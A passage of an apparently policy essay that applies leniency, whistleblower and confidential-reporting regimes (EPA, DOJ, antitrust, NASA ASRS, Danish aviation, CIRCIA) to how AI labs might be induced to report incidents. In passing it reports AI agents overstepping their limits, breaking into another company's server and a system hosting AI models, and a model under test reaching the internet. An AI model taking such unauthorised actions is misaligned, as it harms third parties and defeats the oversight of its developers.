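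The signal is less reliable for companies with a bad history. In a 2008 version of the study, Toffel and Short found evidence of fewer abnormal events causing toxic pollution among disclosers with clean records, but not among those with problematic records. They also found no evidence that regulators had reduced their scrutiny of the second group, whereas Stafford found that those facilities received the largest reduction in inspections. The two studies may disagree because they measured different things. Both results are reasons not to promise lighter scrutiny to a lab with repeated incidents just because it has reported one more.

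### Prosecutors and cartels

In March 2026 the Department of Justice issued its first self-disclosure policy for all corporate crime apart from antitrust offences. Prosecutors will decline to charge a company that voluntarily discloses misconduct, cooperates fully and repairs the damage in good time, unless certain aggravating circumstances apply. The company still has to give up its illegal profits and compensate victims, according to the law firm Venable's *DOJ Standardizes Its Corporate Criminal Enforcement Framework* (2026). A company that narrowly fails to qualify gets 50–75% off its fine. (Prosecutors call this a "near miss", a term with a different meaning in safety reporting.) The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) notes that this discount is smaller than before, and that some disclosures to other agencies may now earn credit.

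The policy gives companies more certainty than EPA's in some respects. It has three main conditions instead of nine, and it replaced separate policies that varied between offices, including one that federal prosecutors in Manhattan had issued only weeks earlier. But it would probably cover few AI incidents, because an agent's intrusion may not be a crime by the company unless someone at the lab meant to break the law. A prosecutor's promise also doesn't stop a regulator from fining the company or the Pentagon from cancelling a contract.

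Antitrust has its own leniency programme, which rewards the first member of a cartel to confess. Under a 1993 reform, that company and its cooperating employees can escape prosecution altogether, but companies that confess later can't.

This creates a race to confess. Suppose two companies fix prices and the authorities have a 0.05 chance of finding out by themselves. With the base-case figures, the leniency ceiling is zero. If each company thinks there is an even chance that the other will confess, the probability of exposure rises to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.5, or 0.525, and the ceiling rises to 47.5, which makes immunity very attractive. Each company also knows that the other has made the same calculation, which makes the other even more likely to confess.

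*Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (Miller, 2009) used all US cartel indictments over 20 years to test whether the 1993 reform improved detection and deterrence. If the reform made cartels easier to detect, discoveries should have jumped soon afterwards. If it also discouraged companies from forming cartels, discoveries should later have fallen below their old level, because there would be fewer cartels to find. The results were consistent with both effects. Nobody can count the cartels that stayed hidden, so this conclusion depends on the model as well as the data.

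A laboratory experiment by Bigoni and colleagues (2012) also found that leniency led to fewer cartels, but the cartels that still formed kept their prices high. European evidence is weaker. Brenner (2009) found no sign that the European Commission's first leniency programme, from 1996, had made collusion harder.

A lab that hides its own incident has no partner who can confess first, so its probability of detection stays low. It may still worry that an employee, an outside testing firm, or a rival that used the same faulty test will report the problem. EPA's policy increases the pressure from employees by denying leniency once a whistleblower has told the government. These pressures are weaker than a cartel member's fear that a partner will confess, because employees and testing firms don't gain immunity by speaking first.

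Governments shouldn't try to recreate the race among cartel members to confess by rewarding only the first lab to report. One confession can expose a whole cartel, so the authorities don't need to offer the other members leniency. But if three labs suffer intrusions through the same flaw, each has its own victims and logs, and the government needs all three reports.

### Does leniency reward carelessness?

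If a lab can escape punishment by reporting, it may take fewer precautions. Suppose a lab saves 3 by skipping a containment check, which adds a one-in-ten chance of an incident that does 40 of damage to another company. If the lab can report the incident and pay only its other reporting costs of 5, skipping the check has an expected cost of 0.5, so the lab skips it to save 3.

The usual solution is to waive the punishment but keep the company's other obligations. If the lab also has to pay the victim 40, the expected cost of skipping the check rises to 4.5, so the lab does the check. Policies at both EPA and the Department of Justice require companies to repair harm even when the agency waives the punishment.

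Taking back what a lab saved by skipping a containment check would not be enough to deter it. A factory that skips required pollution controls breaks the law every day, so it always has a violation to disclose and a saving to return. When a lab skips a containment check, nine times out of ten no incident follows and the lab keeps the saving. Returning the saving of 3 after an incident adds only 0.3 to the expected cost of skipping the check, so most of the deterrence has to come from compensation.

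Compensation discourages reporting, because a lab that reports is sure to pay the victim, whereas one that stays silent pays only if someone finds out. In the example, reporting now costs 45 even with full immunity. Silence costs an expected 0.3 × (100 + 40), or 42, so the lab hides the incident. To get the report, the government has to raise the penalty for concealment above 110. If the chance of detection were 0.05 instead of 0.3, the penalty would have to exceed 860.

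That figure overstates the difficulty, because the incidents that are hardest to detect often haven't hurt anyone yet. When a contractor has copied some weights but not used them, or a lab has found a dangerous capability before anyone exploited it, there is little to compensate, so immunity doesn't leave the lab's victims worse off. The conflict is most serious when the harm is large and the victim can't trace it to the lab. A heavy penalty for concealment is essential for those incidents.

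As Stafford explains, Innes showed that the benefit of early repair can justify penalizing companies that report less than the penalty they could expect if they stayed silent, even though companies then take somewhat fewer precautions. In *Self-policing in a Targeted Enforcement Regime*, Stafford models lighter enforcement for companies that disclose violations. In her model, companies find, repair and disclose more accidental violations, but under reasonable conditions they may also do this instead of deliberately complying. This is another reason to refuse leniency to a lab that knowingly skipped a required safeguard, even if it reported the resulting incident the same day.

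### Trivial reports, decoys and delays

Companies can exploit leniency even when they follow its terms, most easily by reporting large numbers of trivial violations. Soon after GTE's disclosure, ten other telecommunications companies reached agreements with EPA covering 1,300 violations at more than 400 facilities, again mostly failures to report. Winston & Strawn's *EPA Announces Renewed Emphasis on Self-Disclosure of Violations* (2018) puts later online disclosures at about 545 a year, more than half of them about emergency planning and similar rules. Each disclosure may be useful, but EPA has to process it. Pfaff and Sanchirico compare EPA to a prosecutor who has to answer every confession and so has less time for serious crimes.

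The EPA now processes routine disclosures automatically. An AI regulator could similarly let labs list minor events in a periodic summary and file individual reports only for incidents above a clearly stated threshold.

Pfaff and Sanchirico suggest that a company might report hundreds of paperwork violations as decoys, so that regulators feel satisfied and look elsewhere, though they had no direct evidence that companies do this. They propose an experiment in which EPA would announce, in selected areas, that disclosure has no effect on the chance of inspection. If minor disclosures then fell in those areas, companies had probably been using them to avoid inspections. An AI regulator could guard against this from the start by choosing which labs to examine without regard to how many minor incidents they report.

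Labs can also choose when to report. Suppose a lab would gain 3 by waiting until after a product launch in 20 days. It loses 25 whenever it reports, but 100 if someone else reveals the incident first. Under a flat 21-day deadline, the lab does better by waiting if the chance of discovery before the launch is below 4%. If the government instead raised the sanction by 1 for each day after the third, waiting 20 days would add 17 to the lab's loss, so it would report straight away.

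A rising sanction has to start from a date that officials can check, or the lab will claim to have discovered the incident later. EPA's standard helps because it depends on what any employee had reason to believe, not on when executives accepted the finding. But under that standard, a lab can lose leniency because one engineer kept quiet about a strange log entry. This gives labs a reason to make it easy for engineers to raise concerns. The government can encourage this by forgiving an engineer's delay if the lab reports promptly once the warning reaches its security team.

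## Choosing who receives a report and how it may be used

A published discount lets a lab predict only the penalty that one agency will impose if the lab reports. Other people may also read the report and can use it in ways the discount doesn't cover.

Suppose a concealed incident has a 10% chance of coming to light, and the lab loses 100 if it does. The expected loss from staying silent is then 10. The regulator waives its whole penalty for labs that report, which leaves 5 in other losses, so the lab reports. Now suppose there is also a 10% chance that the report reaches an official whom the waiver doesn't bind and who uses it to do the lab 100 of damage. The expected loss from reporting rises to 15, so the lab stays silent. It would report only if the chance of the report reaching that official were below 5%.

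An agency that has other business with a lab can't easily promise to use the lab's reports only for learning. If the agency enforces the law, ignoring a violation it has read about looks like neglect of duty. If it buys the lab's models, its staff can't forget a reported weakness when the next contract comes up, and probably shouldn't. If its leaders are publicly quarrelling with the lab, they can use a report against it.

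### Why American pilots report to NASA

Aviation regulators faced this problem in the 1970s. In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit high ground on its approach to Washington, killing 92 people. Christensen (2007) writes in *Learning from Incidents* that the crash led to the first US reporting system. According to *NASA ASRS Reports*, a guide from the pilots' association AOPA, the investigation revealed how little safety information people in aviation shared.

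The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began inviting voluntary reports in April 1975. It was an awkward recipient because it enforces aviation rules and punishes people who break them, as Eisenbraun points out in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*. NASA, the space and aeronautics agency, has no power over pilots' licences. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) explains that the FAA expected people to submit more reports if NASA received and analysed them, because NASA could keep reporters anonymous. The two agencies signed an agreement in August 1975. The Aviation Safety Reporting System opened on 15 April 1976, according to the pilots' website Boldmethod.

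A report goes through these steps:

1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or anyone else sends NASA a form describing what happened. A strip on the form carries the reporter's name and contact details.
2. NASA staff screen the report. If it describes a crime, they send it to the Department of Justice and the FAA. If it describes an accident, they send it to the accident investigators and the FAA. In both cases the names stay on.
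3. For every other report, NASA stamps the strip with the date and returns it to the reporter as a receipt. It keeps no copy.
4. Staff delete anything else that could identify the reporter or other people in the report.
5. NASA warns the FAA about urgent hazards and publishes regular findings from the rest.

The FAA has promised not to ask for the reports, and its regulations forbid using them, or information derived from them, to punish anyone, except in cases of crimes and accidents. If the FAA hears about the same violation from someone else, the pilot can produce the stamped strip. The FAA may still record a violation, but it won't fine the pilot or suspend the licence if the violation was inadvertent and involved no crime, accident or lack of competence, and if the FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years. The pilot must also have filed the report within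 ten days of the violation, or of when he or she became aware of it or should have.

NASA's summary of the rule counts the ten days from the event. This makes little difference to pilots, who usually know about an event straight away, but labs often find out later. Anthropic took about ten weeks to notice the false police tip, so a ten-day limit starting from the event would have excluded it.

Under this arrangement, filing a report doesn't make the FAA any more likely to catch the pilot, and it removes the penalty if the FAA does. The form is free to post, so even a pilot who sees only a 5% chance of being caught gains by filing. AOPA says that pilots often file for this reason. By contrast, a company that uses EPA's Audit Policy tells the EPA about its own violations in return for a reduced penalty.

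NASA has received over 1.5 million reports, according to Boldmethod, and the FAA says confidentiality has never been breached under NASA's management. The total shows that people in aviation will report their own mistakes in large numbers to a government agency that can't punish them, though it doesn't show how much of this is due to NASA's role and how much to the waiver.

### Denmark's reform

Danish pilots and controllers report to the aviation regulator itself. The regulator learned how much confidentiality mattered when it had to reveal what was in its reports under freedom-of-information law in 1997. Christensen, who worked there, says airlines complained and accident investigators stopped supplying extra information. By 1998 the number of reports had fallen to half its 1996 level.

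Denmark's parliament unanimously changed the law on reporting aviation incidents in 2001. Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003) dates the change to August. The new law made it illegal not to report an incident, made it illegal to disclose a report, and barred prosecutors from using a report against the person who filed it. SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024) adds that the reports are exempt from freedom-of-information law.

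A reporter has to file within 72 hours. The immunity doesn't cover accidents, sabotage, gross negligence or substance abuse. An employer may still retrain a controller whose report reveals poor skills, or remove them from the job, as long as the purpose isn't to punish.

The Danish law also covers events that involve two people. If a pilot reports a controller's mistake, the controller keeps immunity by reporting it too. EPA's policy can deny leniency to a company once someone else has complained. The Danish rule would suit AI incidents better, because a lab would still have a reason to send the government its own logs after a victim had come forward.

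According to Global Aviation Information Network's *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), Danish air traffic controllers filed 980 reports in the first year, compared with 15 the year before. The 980 figure is plausible because Denmark's official paper counts 3,617 reports of all kinds in 2002, about 24% of them from air traffic control, or roughly 870 for a slightly different period.

But the 15 is a poor baseline, because much of the 65-fold rise came from kinds of event that nobody had reported before the new system. Events reported under both systems are a better measure of the reform, and reports of them rose less. Reports of aircraft coming closer together than the rules allow rose about threefold, from 15 to between 40 and 50. Reports on flight operations, which pilots had also filed under the old system, rose by more than 75%.

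Most of the rise in reports probably came from greater candour, because incidents involving Danish controllers are unlikely to have tripled in a year. But the figures can't show whether the duty to report, confidentiality or immunity mattered most, because the law introduced all three at once.

The fall after 1997 is better evidence about confidentiality, because the main change was that outsiders could read the reports. A Dutch case offers similar evidence. In 1998 a Delta jet taking off from Amsterdam had to stop because a towed Boeing 747 was crossing the runway. Prosecutors took three controllers to court, which found them partly to blame but didn't punish them. Moxon writes that Eurocontrol, Europe's air traffic agency, believes the case cut the number of reports by 50%. The prospect of a trial seems to have been enough to deter people from reporting. PSQH, a patient safety magazine,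 cites research that found comparable falls in other confidential systems after a threat of exposure.

Another Danish series shows why report counts are hard to interpret. In autumn 2002 the regulator ran a campaign against runway incursions, in which an aircraft enters a runway without clearance. Reported incursions by private pilots rose from 23 that year to 52 in 2003, then fell to 9 by 2006. The campaign probably made pilots notice more incursions at first and commit fewer later. Reports of all kinds averaged about 3,700 a year over the period, so a general decline in willingness to report doesn't explain the fall.

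New Zealand gave people who reported weaker protection than Denmark did. Its aviation authority also received reports itself, and it let its law-enforcement staff use them only if it judged that someone had been reckless. But the law still made ordinary carelessness an offence, and the authority's director could decide each case. The authority believed that many people hesitated to report. The comparison suggests that a regulator can receive candid reports about conduct it might otherwise punish, provided that the law, and not only its own policy, stops it from using them.

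### Why labs can't be anonymous

Denmark had more than 6,000 licence holders, so a report without a name could have come from any of them. Only a handful of companies train frontier models. If a report described agents that took over a company's software server and then broke into a system hosting AI models, everyone in the industry would know whose agents they were, even if the report didn't name the company that trained them.

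Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, note that readers of an anonymous report could sometimes identify the developer just from the tests it ran. They suggest giving anonymous versions to rival labs and outside experts, and full versions to trustworthy government bodies. This is sensible, but it still identifies the lab to the government bodies that could punish it.

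A government also can't remove a lab's name from a report the way NASA removes a pilot's. NASA looks for patterns across many reports and rarely needs to contact a particular pilot again. After a theft of model weights, officials have to ask the lab whether it has shut out the thief, what else is missing, and who is in danger.

The NASA system would suit near misses better than accidents, which it was never meant to cover. Near misses leave no victims who need to know which lab was responsible. They are also likely to be more common and less distinctive. A report that "a model under test got internet access through a faulty setting" could have come from any lab, and other labs could check their own settings after reading it.

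For actual incidents, the protection has to come from limits on what readers may do with the report.

### CIRCIA as a model for use restrictions

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) contains a full set of such limits. It will require companies in sectors such as energy and finance to report serious cyber incidents to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security.

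- **Enforcement.** Federal, state and local authorities may not penalise or regulate a company using information that they obtained solely through its report to CISA. A regulator escapes this limit if it lets companies meet its own reporting rules by filing with CISA.
- **Private lawsuits.** Nobody can use the report as evidence, or demand it from the company, in a court case. The same goes for drafts and other documents that the company made only to prepare the report.
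- **Public records.** Journalists and rivals can't obtain the report under federal or state freedom-of-information laws.
- **Independent evidence.** The company can still face punishment or a lawsuit over the incident itself. Its ordinary logs and emails remain available to a court, even if the report describes them.

Limiting who receives a report and how it may be used can change a lab's decision even when the government has already waived its penalty. In the earlier example of a contractor who copies a lab's weights, the lab loses 5 whether it reports or stays silent. If 2 of the 5 it loses by reporting comes from opponents using the report in court, keeping the report out of court lowers that loss to 3, and the lab reports.

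If a report protected every fact in it, a lab could attach all its logs to keep victims from obtaining them. Leaving the lab's ordinary records open to courts prevents this abuse.

The word "solely" is a weakness, though, because a regulator could read the report, demand the lab's logs, and then say its evidence came from the logs. The most useful information in a report about a hidden incident is that the incident happened. The FAA's rule is stricter because it also forbids the use of information derived from a report. A rule for labs could use the FAA's wording and require officials to show that they had another source, such as a complaint from the victim, a tip from an employee, or an inspection they had already scheduled. They could prove this easily if they recorded what they knew on the day the report arrived.

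CIRCIA would need another change before it suited AI. It makes an exception that lets the government use reports to investigate and prosecute crimes arising from the incident. In an ordinary cyberattack the suspect is the hacker, so this exception helps the company that reports. If a lab's own AI agent broke into a system, the suspect might be the lab. The exception should cover outsiders and employees who acted deliberately, but not the company that reported.

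The law also gives less protection to companies that stay silent. If CISA suspects an unreported incident, it can ask the company for information. A company that answers this request keeps the protections of a report. If it doesn't answer, CISA can issue a subpoena. Answers to a subpoena don't get those protections, and CISA can pass them to prosecutors or regulators.

Compulsory reporting has not started. CISA proposed its detailed rule in April 2024, missed an October 2025 legal deadline to finish it, and sent a final version to the White House for review on 1 October 2026. Mascellino (2026) reports in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* that the review was still pending on 10 November. Once the rule takes effect, companies will have to report an incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it occurred, and a ransom payment within 24 hours.

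For now, only federal civilian agencies have to report to CISA. Other organisations can report voluntarily, and a separate programme for critical-infrastructure information can protect what they submit from disclosure. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* (2026), notes that the government has not published the final text of the reporting rule, and lists which companies the rule will cover among the issues to watch.

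Even a broad rule would not cover many AI incidents, because CIRCIA puts the duty to report on the company whose systems are affected. In the Hugging Face case, the duty would fall on Hugging Face. OpenAI might have had to report the takeover of its own server, but not what its agents did next.

### Five possible recipients

Kolt and colleagues want any government recipient to have secure systems, technical skill, enough resources and authority to act on what it learns, and the independence to act impartially. They also suggest that different bodies could receive different kinds of report. The United States already has several candidates. According to Hoefer, the October guidance on AI incidents from CISA, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the National Security Agency (NSA) sets up voluntary channels to all three. The Pentagon's Emil Michael is building another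 channel, and labs can tell each other about incidents through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

| Recipient | Power over labs | Best use of a report | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | Sets technical standards; can't fine anyone | Comparing failures across labs and designing tests | Needs a law to keep reports from agencies that punish |
| NSA | Part of the Pentagon's department | Tracing foreign thieves of model weights | May want the hacking methods that a report describes |
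| CISA | Can issue subpoenas under CIRCIA, but not fines | Warning other possible victims | Specialises in attacks on computers, not in how models behave |
| Pentagon channel | Buys models and can exclude suppliers | Protecting military systems | A report can affect contracts |
| Frontier Model Forum | None | Warning other labs quickly | Leaves out victims, the public and, so far, government |

The Pentagon channel has the most serious conflict of interest. Officials there must decide which models soldiers can rely on, so they have a legitimate reason to hold a reported failure against a supplier. They are also still in court with Anthropic. The department needs to know about flaws in the models it uses, but it can learn about them through its contracts without receiving every incident report from every lab.

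The NSA has much of the same problem, since it belongs to the same department. It is also interested in new ways of breaking into computers, so a lab may hesitate to describe a dangerous capability to it in detail. But if a foreign government has stolen a lab's weights, few other organizations are as likely as the NSA to find out where they went.

NIST is the most similar to NASA. It has technical staff, can't impose penalties, and doesn't need to take sides over what a lab should have done. But it belongs to the Department of Commerce, whose secretary works for the president, and a determined White House could ask for its files. Although NASA is also part of the executive branch, it has no names to hand over because it returns the strips with pilots' names on them. NIST would have to keep labs' names, and only a law could protect those names.

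The Frontier Model Forum raises the fewest problems of trust. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes an agreement that its members signed in March 2025. Under it, Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI share information about vulnerabilities, threats such as attempts to steal a model, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. They may use this information only for listed purposes, such as testing models and improving safeguards. The Forum says the agreement has already led its members to make concrete improvements, but it gives no examples and has an interest in the agreement looking successful.

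It is also unclear whether an agent's intrusion into another company belongs on the Forum's list. A lab could share information about the ability the agent displayed without saying what the agent did with it. The Forum also has no authority to make a member help a victim.

The Forum warns that labs will share less if sharing can trigger a legal duty to report. The concern is reasonable, though it comes from the companies that such a duty would bind. The simplest answer is to have the incident itself trigger the duty, so that a lab would owe the government a report whether or not it had told the Forum.

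A sensible division would send access breaches to CISA, and model misbehaviour, dangerous capabilities and near misses to NIST. CISA could bring in the NSA when it suspects a foreign thief. A lab should have to file only once, because each additional agency that can act freely on a report adds to the risk of a large sanction. The use restrictions should also bind any agency that receives the information second-hand. For example, CIRCIA's ban on using reports for enforcement binds regulators at every level of government, not only CISA.

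### What victims and the public need to know

Confidential reporting can harm people who don't receive the reports. Victims who don't know about a break-in can't replace their passwords. Customers can't choose the more careful lab, and voters can't tell whether officials responded well. Other labs miss warnings like OpenAI's announcement in July, which prompted Anthropic to check its own systems.

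Secrecy also makes favouritism harder to spot. If all reports go to one office that releases nothing, officials could excuse a friendly lab and punish a hostile one for the same failure without outsiders noticing. Restrictions on how reports may be used are meant partly to prevent such treatment, so a reporting channel that hides it would undermine them.

Denmark's regulator publishes an annual report with all names removed. The first editions were mainly statistics, but from 2004 the regulator added analysis and an account of its own response. A yearly account of how officials handled AI incidents would be even more valuable, because labs need that track record to estimate what will happen if they report.

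Statistics alone won't satisfy a victim, though, and the public learns little from them about a particular lab. A lab can ease the conflict by sending separate reports to the victim, the government and the public, each with its own contents and limits on use.

| Audience | What the lab tells it | When | Permitted use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim | What the model or intruder reached, and what the victim should repair or replace | Within hours of finding out | Any, including a claim for compensation |
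| Government | A short first notice, then logs, causes and repairs | Within 72 hours, with the full account later | Safety work; penalties for the incident need independent evidence |
| Public | What happened, how serious it was, and what the lab and the government did about it | After urgent repairs, by a fixed date | Any |

The notice to the victim can be brief. It must include enough for the victim to protect itself and know whom to ask for compensation. It doesn't have to explain why the model misbehaved or who at the lab missed a warning, the details a lab most fears seeing in court.

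Splitting the government's report in two deals with another of the Forum's objections, that short deadlines produce unreliable reports if the lab is expected to have already found the cause. The first notice needs to include only what the lab knows and what it is still investigating. If the 72 hours had started on 12 August, when OpenAI's security team had recorded the Medicare incident, the Australian government would have had a first notice by 15 August, 26 days before OpenAI's email.

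The public version can leave out the victim's name if the victim asks, as the organisations in Anthropic's October cases did. It should also leave out instructions that would help someone repeat an attack. A lab may have to build safeguards before it reveals even that a dangerous capability exists. Kolt and colleagues would let labs share such information with only some of the government bodies that receive other reports. A fixed date for review would stop a lab or an agency from postponing publication forever.

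Publicity still discourages reporting. Suppose the government waives its penalty, and the lab loses 5 from reporting and another 10 from a public summary that names it. With a 0.1 chance of discovery and a penalty of 100 for concealment, the lab loses 15 by reporting and expects to lose 10 by staying silent, so it hides the incident. If the penalty for concealment rises to 250, the expected loss from silence becomes 25, and the lab reports despite the publicity. A government that wants named public reports therefore has to punish concealment more heavily than one that keeps everything confidential. For near misses, it can avoid the need for heavier punishment by publishing reports without the lab's name, since there are no victims to inform.

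## Making a promise of leniency hold

Limits on how officials may use a report help a lab only if officials respect those limits after reading it. Suppose the government promises to waive its penalty for labs that report, and a lab reports that someone has stolen its weights. Once the lab has reported, it can't take the facts back. Punishing the lab would show angry voters that someone had been held accountable and would warn other labs to take more care. Promising leniency helped the government get the report, but the government now has reason to break that promise. Economists call this a commitment problem, and companies can foresee it.

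In the base case, a lab that reports loses 5 if the government keeps its promise. Each percentage point of risk that the government will break the promise and impose a further 100 adds 1 to the lab's expected loss. A lab that expects to lose 30 by staying silent will report as long as it puts that risk below 25%. When the chance of detection is 0.05, it expects to lose only 5 by staying silent, so any risk of a broken promise will stop it from reporting.

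Governments have a reason to keep a promise of leniency, because they would lose future reports by breaking it. Suppose an official would gain 20 from punishing a lab, but would then lose reports worth 10 a year. An official who expects four more years in office would lose 40 and keeps the promise, while one who is leaving in a year would lose only 10 and breaks it. If the incident causes a public outcry that raises the gain to 60, both officials break it. Reputation therefore protects labs least after the most serious incidents. It also works only if other labs recognise a broken promise, which is difficult when officials punish a lab by declining to renew its contract a year later.

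### Stolt-Nielsen

The best-documented broken promise comes from antitrust, where the first cartel member to confess can escape prosecution. In *United States of America v. Stolt-Nielsen S.A., et al*, federal judge Kauffman (2007) recounts how the Justice Department's Antitrust Division withdrew that protection from Stolt-Nielsen, a shipping company. In 1998 the company had agreed with two rivals, Odfjell and Jo Tankers, not to compete for certain customers. Its chief lawyer found evidence of this early in 2002, raised the matter, resigned and sued. The company introduced a new antitrust policy that March. In November *The Wall Street Journal* reported the lawsuit, the division opened an investigation, and Stolt-Nielsen asked about leniency.

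The two sides signed an agreement on 15 January 2003, in which the division promised not to prosecute the company for anything it had done in connection with the cartel before that date. Stolt-Nielsen stated that it had taken "prompt and effective action" to leave the cartel on discovering it, and promised full cooperation. The division couldn't have convicted any company in the industry without Stolt-Nielsen's evidence, which led to fines of $42.5 million for Odfjell and $19.5 million for Jo Tankers, and to prison for executives from both.

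On 8 April 2003, less than three months after signing the agreement, the division suspended it, saying that Stolt-Nielsen had stayed in the cartel until at least the second half of 2002. The Litigator (2008) notes that the division had not spoken to the company's executives before revoking their immunity. The division arrested one of them that June and formally withdrew leniency in March 2004.

Stolt-Nielsen had already sued to stop a prosecution, and a district judge ruled in its favor in January 2005. The appeals court reversed in 2006 because courts can't stop the executive branch from bringing charges. The court said the company could rely on the agreement only after it was indicted, which happened that September. Kauffman dismissed the charges on 29 November 2007.

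The dispute was over the word "discovered", which the division had left undefined. The division argued that the company had discovered the cartel in March 2002 and had to leave at once. The agreement gave no date of discovery, and nobody from the company had told the division when its involvement ended. Kauffman treated the agreement as a contract, read its ambiguities against the government that had drafted it, and found that the division had not proved a breach. The division may have sincerely believed that Stolt-Nielsen had misled it, but it had already used the company's evidence when it decided, on its own, that the company didn't qualify.

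AI labs could easily face the same argument. If leniency required "prompt and effective action" on discovery, officials could date OpenAI's discovery of its agents' misconduct to either 27 June, when an alert reached its responders, or 5 July, when it recognised the compromise. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests two days after the later date. A rule for labs should specify which event counts as discovery and what the lab must do within a stated time.

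Stolt-Nielsen won, but the dispute lasted more than four and a half years. Suppose a lab knows that courts would eventually enforce a promise of leniency, but expects a 10% chance of a similar dispute, on which it would spend 60. This raises its expected loss from reporting from 5 to 11. If it expects to lose 10 by staying silent, it won't report.

In November 2008 the division revised its model agreement. *Recent Developments Relating to the Antitrust Division's Corporate Leniency Program* (Hammond, 2009) explains the new terms. A company now gets notice and a meeting before the division withdraws leniency. In return, it accepts the burden of proving that it qualifies and agrees not to go to court over a withdrawal until prosecutors have charged it. Hammond, a senior official in the division, presented these terms as clarifications. The lawyers Behre, Barcella and colleagues (2009), in *DOJ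 Antitrust Divisions Revised Leniency Program Further Restricts Corporate Options*, called them a direct response to the government's defeat. Their reading is more convincing on the burden of proof, since Kauffman had placed that burden on the division. Notice and a meeting would have helped Stolt-Nielsen, but the new burden would have made its case harder to win.

Hammond points out that the division had revoked leniency only once in more than 100 agreements since 1993. A cautious company might still give that one case a lot of weight, because it can't tell whether its own facts are similar. Flack and Segura (2009), in *Justice Department Clarifies Its Antitrust Leniency Policy*, thought the case had damaged the programme's reputation and might have driven companies away, though nobody can count the companies that decided not to confess.

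### Other authorities and private lawsuits

Even if an agency keeps its promise, others can still take action against the company. The antitrust agreements bind only the Antitrust Division, so another prosecutor could charge the company with fraud over the same cartel. According to Hammond, no prosecutor had done this by 2009 for offences that were an integral part of a cartel. That record reassures antitrust lawyers, but AI labs have no similar record to rely on.

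Private lawsuits are a larger worry in antitrust. A company that confesses gives its customers good reason to sue, and it can't easily deny what it has admitted. Leniency applications began falling around 2015, according to OECD data, and competition lawyers have argued since then about whether private damages caused the decline.

The timing gives that explanation some support. In 2014 the European Union adopted a directive that made it easier for cartel victims to claim compensation, and member states had until December 2016 to put it into national law. Companies could anticipate the change, so applications might have fallen before the new rules took effect. The directive also protected companies that confessed. Claimants can't obtain or use their leniency statements, and a company with immunity normally owes compensation only to its own direct and indirect customers and suppliers.

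But applications also fell outside Europe, where the directive didn't apply. Some of the decline may have been a return to normal after large international cases in car parts and finance produced a wave of confessions. Companies may also have formed fewer cartels because leniency deterred them, or become better at hiding them. A company that sells worldwide has to apply to many authorities at once, which makes confessing harder. And if authorities relied on confessions and started fewer investigations of their own, staying silent became less risky. Private damages probably discouraged some applicants, but the data can't separate their effect from that of the other causes.

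Cartel victims in the United States can normally recover three times their loss from any member of the cartel. Dorsey (2008) explains that in 2004 Congress ended triple damages for successful leniency applicants. If three companies each overcharged their customers by 40, any one of them could face a claim for 360, but a company with leniency would owe only its own 40 if it cooperated with the claimants. Daily Journal's *US DOJ gives important new guidance for antitrust leniency* describes the law's aim as strengthening the leniency programme while making sure that victims "are not forgotten".

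A similar law would suit AI incidents. In the earlier example, an intrusion does 40 of damage to another company, and a lab with full immunity loses 45 by reporting and 42 by staying silent. If courts could award triple damages only against labs that concealed an incident, the lab would lose 0.3 × (100 + 120), or 66, by staying silent. It would then report, and the victim would still receive full compensation.

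### Protection that runs out

From 1968 to 1971, years before NASA began to collect pilots' reports, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) took no action against pilots who reported near collisions. Reports rose when this immunity began and fell after it ended. By then pilots knew how to report and that the FAA wanted the information, so the fall suggests that protection had been a large part of why they reported. The FAA also tightened control of the airspace around busy airports during this period, which may have prevented some near collisions but can't explain why reports rose.

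Private parties can let protection lapse too. In Aviation Safety Action Programs, airline employees report to a committee of airline, union and FAA representatives. Each programme depends on an agreement that the parties have to renew. In 2008 several programmes for pilots, including the one at American Airlines, stopped because unions and managers couldn't agree on how far airlines could discipline pilots over their reports. The FAA was still willing to be lenient, but pilots also needed a promise from their employers.

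An end date does the least harm if reports made before it stay protected permanently. If officials could use those reports against labs once the law expired, labs would have reason to stop reporting well before then. Suppose a lab finds an intrusion a month before the protection expires and needs three months to investigate. If protection depends on the date of the first notice, the lab can send a short notice before the deadline and the details afterward.

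### The memorandum of 7 December 2026

In October the White House task force on AI warned labs that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (quoted in Stan). That month the administration also embraced legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety, according to *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026). By December the administration was offering to reduce liability for companies that report safety incidents.

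The offer is a presidential memorandum to federal agencies, described in *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months* (Stan, 2026), which relays Bloomberg's account. Agencies have 12 months to encourage companies to share information about cyber threats voluntarily. They also have to review their rules and suggest how to reduce the legal risk companies face when they report an incident. Companies remain responsible for fixing the weaknesses they report and strengthening their defences.

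On this account, the memorandum doesn't protect anybody yet, but it starts a process that could lead agencies to offer different protections on different dates. A lab with an incident to report this month might prefer to wait and see what the agencies propose. The administration could remove that reason for delay by announcing now that any later protection will cover reports made since 7 December.

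It is also unclear which companies the administration has in mind. A Korean report of the same story, *美, AI 해킹 위협 대응⋯자진 신고 기업 법적 책임 완화 추진* (정, 2026), describes people and companies that report a vulnerability or an incident they find so that someone can repair or prevent harm. This wording could include an AI lab. But both accounts present the memorandum as a response to hackers who use AI, which suggests that officials were thinking mainly of the organisations under attack.

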